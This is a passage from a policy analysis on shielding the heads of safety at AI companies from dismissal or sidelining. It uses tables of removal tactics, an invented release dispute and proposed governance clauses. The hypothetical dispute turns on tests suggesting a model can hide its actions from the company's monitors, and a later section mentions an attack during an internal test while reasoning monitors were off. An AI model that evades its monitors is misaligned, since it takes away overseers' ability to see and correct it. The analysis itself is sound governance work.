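| Withholding information | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | There is no formal decision to review |
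| Cutting staff or computing power | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | It looks like ordinary budgeting |
| Dismissing deputies | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | The rule covers one person |
| Leaving an interim head in place | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | An interim head has no protected post |
| Buying a resignation | Misses | Slows | Misses | Slows | Slows | Someone who can refuse to go can ask for more |
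| Replacing the board | Misses | Slows | Slows | Stops | Stops | New directors can vote differently, but can't change the law |

The last row assumes that a law or government order contains the rule. If the rule is in the bylaws, new directors may be able to repeal it.

A stronger protection makes no difference to five of the eight tactics. In their plain versions, neither a board vote nor a consent rule, which no American company is close to accepting, covers a change of reporting line. Some existing rules go further. The Basel text, for example, includes "other changes" to a risk chief's position, so it covers more constructive removals than a much stronger rule that applies only to dismissal.

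Withholding information is the hardest tactic to catch, because a safety head may not know what is missing. Outside evaluators might notice. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organizations would work inside the company as assessors, after Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one critic, Sydney Von Arx, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under the current terms,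 an assessor would probably hear about a sidelined safety head only if OpenAI had approved contact with that person in advance or agreed to the conversation.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broader on paper. It includes office space, hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic has told staff to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

A rich company can afford to pay even a strongly protected safety head to resign. In the hypothetical example, the safety head has two years left, a salary of $2 million a year and $30 million in shares still to come. If she is an at-will employee, the company can dismiss her before she receives the shares, so she might accept $5 million to resign quietly. If it can dismiss her only for cause, staying is worth about $34 million to her, so the company has to offer at least that much, which is still less than a day of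 the developer's revenue.

### An invented dispute

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in four weeks. Its head of safety must approve each release, and she refuses this one because tests suggest that the model can hide what it is doing from the company's monitors. She wants to delay the release by ten weeks to find out whether it can. The chief executive thinks the tests are flawed and tries to dismiss her. If that fails, he will give the power to approve releases to a new vice president of research and safety, while she keeps her title, salary and office. The directors would oppose both moves.

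Without any protection, he dismisses her on the first day, an interim head approves the model, and it comes out on time.

| Protection | Attempt to dismiss her | Reorganization, if the rule covers only dismissal | Reorganization, if the rule also covers loss of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Directors refuse in week two | Release on time | Directors refuse again, so the release waits |
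| Fixed term | Directors find no exceptional circumstances | Release on time | Directors refuse again, so the release waits |
| Notice | Takes effect on day 30 | Release on time | Also takes effect on day 30, so the release is two days late |
| For cause | He has no valid ground | Release on time | He has no valid ground, but could break the rule and pay damages |
| Consent | The outside body refuses after about six weeks | Release on time | No effect without consent, so the release waits |

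If the rule covers only dismissal, the model is released on schedule under every design. The chief executive might even find it easier to reorganize before requesting consent to a dismissal. Under the EU institutions' new procedure, for instance, an institution that requests consent commits to leaving the officer's duties unchanged until the supervisor decides, so a chief executive who had already made the request would have to withdraw it before reorganizing.

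Even if both rules cover loss of duties, a for-cause rule in the United States may protect a head of safety less well than a required board vote. A company that breaks a for-cause promise in an employment contract usually pays damages, but long after the model has been released. A chief executive who ignores the directors risks losing his job the same week, if they are willing to use their power.

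The notice rule adds two days because the chief executive began the process as soon as the head of safety refused. Notice would matter more if the regulator used the 30 days to interview her and warn the company that it might be breaking its own safety framework.

If the safety head is wrong, enforcing the rule delays the release by ten weeks for no benefit. The independent directors could avoid this by hearing both sides in week two and voting directly on the release. If they overruled her on the record, the model would come out on time and she would keep her job. If they sided with her, the chief executive could no longer present the dispute as a personnel matter.

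The example fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because Anthropic's policy requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve certain decisions. At OpenAI, leadership can release a model without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so a chief executive would not need to move anyone. The check would be the nonprofit's committee, which can halt a release but would depend on the safety head being willing to report the problem.

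### Clauses for a sturdier rule

A sturdier rule could adopt any of the five protections and add the following clauses. The numbers are illustrative.

- Removal includes dismissal, suspension, transfer and non-renewal. It also includes any change that takes away the safety head's part in release decisions, access to models and incident records, or direct line to the board's safety committee, and any cut of more than a fifth in the safety team's share of staff or computing power within a year.
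- An acting safety head has the same protections from the first day. If the company has made no permanent appointment after 90 days, the committee may make one.
- The safety head may speak to the committee at any time without the chief executive present, and must have the chance to do so before any vote on removal.
- The company must tell the committee before it dismisses a senior member of the safety team, and must give that person a chance to reply to the committee.
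- On leaving for any reason, the safety head sends the committee and a regulator a statement of any serious disagreement about safety in the past year. No contract may restrict the statement or make pay or shares depend on it.

Companies already write definitions like the one in the first clause. Many American executives' contracts let them resign for "good reason" and collect severance if the company shrinks their job. Federal tax rules describe a standard version, which includes a material reduction in the executive's authority, in the budget they control, or in the authority of the person they report to. Paying a safety head to leave is the wrong remedy here, but the same definition could trigger a board vote or a notice instead. Without it, someone forced out this way would have to rely on the general law of constructive discharge. That law usually requires conditions so intolerable that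 a reasonable person would feel compelled to resign, and losing a reporting line would rarely qualify.

The clause measures the safety team's share of computing power because the total at AI companies grows so fast. If the team has 5% of the total, and the company triples its computing power but leaves the safety team's allocation unchanged, the team's share falls to 1.7%. The Superalignment pledge had a similar weakness, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, spread over four years. The company could put off most of it and still say it intended to keep its promise. Delaying would be harder if the company had to report a figure to the committee every quarter.

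A chief executive could still cut the share by 19% each year, and no threshold prevents that. The safety head's right to speak to the committee is a better protection against gradual cuts than a more complicated formula.

That right also has to work before a dispute begins. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed wrote to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, but they published the letter a week after losing their jobs and their access to the evidence. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. If that is right, some directors already knew about some of those contacts, and a rule could have required the company to hear from those directors before it dismissed the researchers.

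The clause on senior staff requires the company to inform the committee but doesn't require a vote, because part-time directors can't make personnel decisions for a whole team. The company could still dismiss a suspected leaker on the same day, provided it told the committee first. If it dismissed three people in one week, the committee would learn of this from the company, with reasons, and could ask to see the investigation file.

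The exit statement would address settlements that buy silence. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company or risk losing shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should not have been there, and the company released former employees from it. A group of current and former AI company staff complained in a public letter that confidentiality agreements still kept them from raising concerns, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Some speak out anyway. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the Senate that he had resigned because he had lost faith in the company's ability to make responsible decisions on its own.

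SB 53 now partly limits such contracts in California. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. A safety head almost certainly would, since the job is to manage catastrophic risk. But the law protects reports of serious dangers and breaches, and it doesn't clearly cover a statement that the company had stopped inviting the safety head to meetings.

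A compulsory statement will often be bland, as auditors' letters usually are. That is tolerable, because a person who has to write something can no longer be paid to stay completely silent, and making a false statement to a regulator carries its own risks.

These clauses would make the company slower to reorganize. OpenAI changed its safety organization at least four times between May 2024 and July 2026, and under the first clause the committee would probably have had to vote on most of those changes. Four votes in just over two years would not be a heavy burden. A larger risk is that safety heads would treat the clause as a right to keep their departments unchanged. The committee should decide whether a change goes ahead, and the safety head should be able to argue against it but not block it.

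### The case for putting safety inside research

Chen argued that the July 2026 merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument, because a safety head who only approves releases sees a model after most of the important choices have been made, including its architecture and how transparent its reasoning is.

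The danger in the Hugging Face attack arose during an internal test, before any release decision, so a veto over releases would have come too late, however well protected the safety head was. OpenAI has said that its monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on those evaluations. Safety staff who worked alongside the people running the evaluation might have asked why the monitors were off.

The researchers OpenAI dismissed also wanted companies to agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. Research leaders settle such questions long before a launch. Balesni posted a proposal on the subject in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and a separate department might lose that kind of access.

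Protecting the safety head's post can further separate its holder from researchers. If the safety head has a private line to the directors, and colleagues know that the chief executive can't easily remove the safety head, researchers may bring that person into discussions later and share less. Some companies have combined the safety and research roles. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder with a large shareholding and authority over research is hard to exclude from a meeting, but he also has more to gain from a release than an ordinary safety head.

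Critics of OpenAI's merger say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, The Next Web reported. In the dispute over METR's access, for example, Glaese wanted to ensure that outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property, according to the company, while Korbak wanted METR to see more. Both concerns were legitimate, but in a combined post one person has to weigh them, and the directors may never hear about the disagreement.

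A company can merge its safety and research teams and still protect its head of safety from removal. Under the clauses above, the committee could have approved OpenAI's merger on condition that the head of safety systems kept a direct line to the committee after moving under Glaese, and that the company filled the post permanently within 90 days. Chen would have got the earlier involvement he wanted, and Heidecke could have told the directors what he thought of the plan before it took effect.
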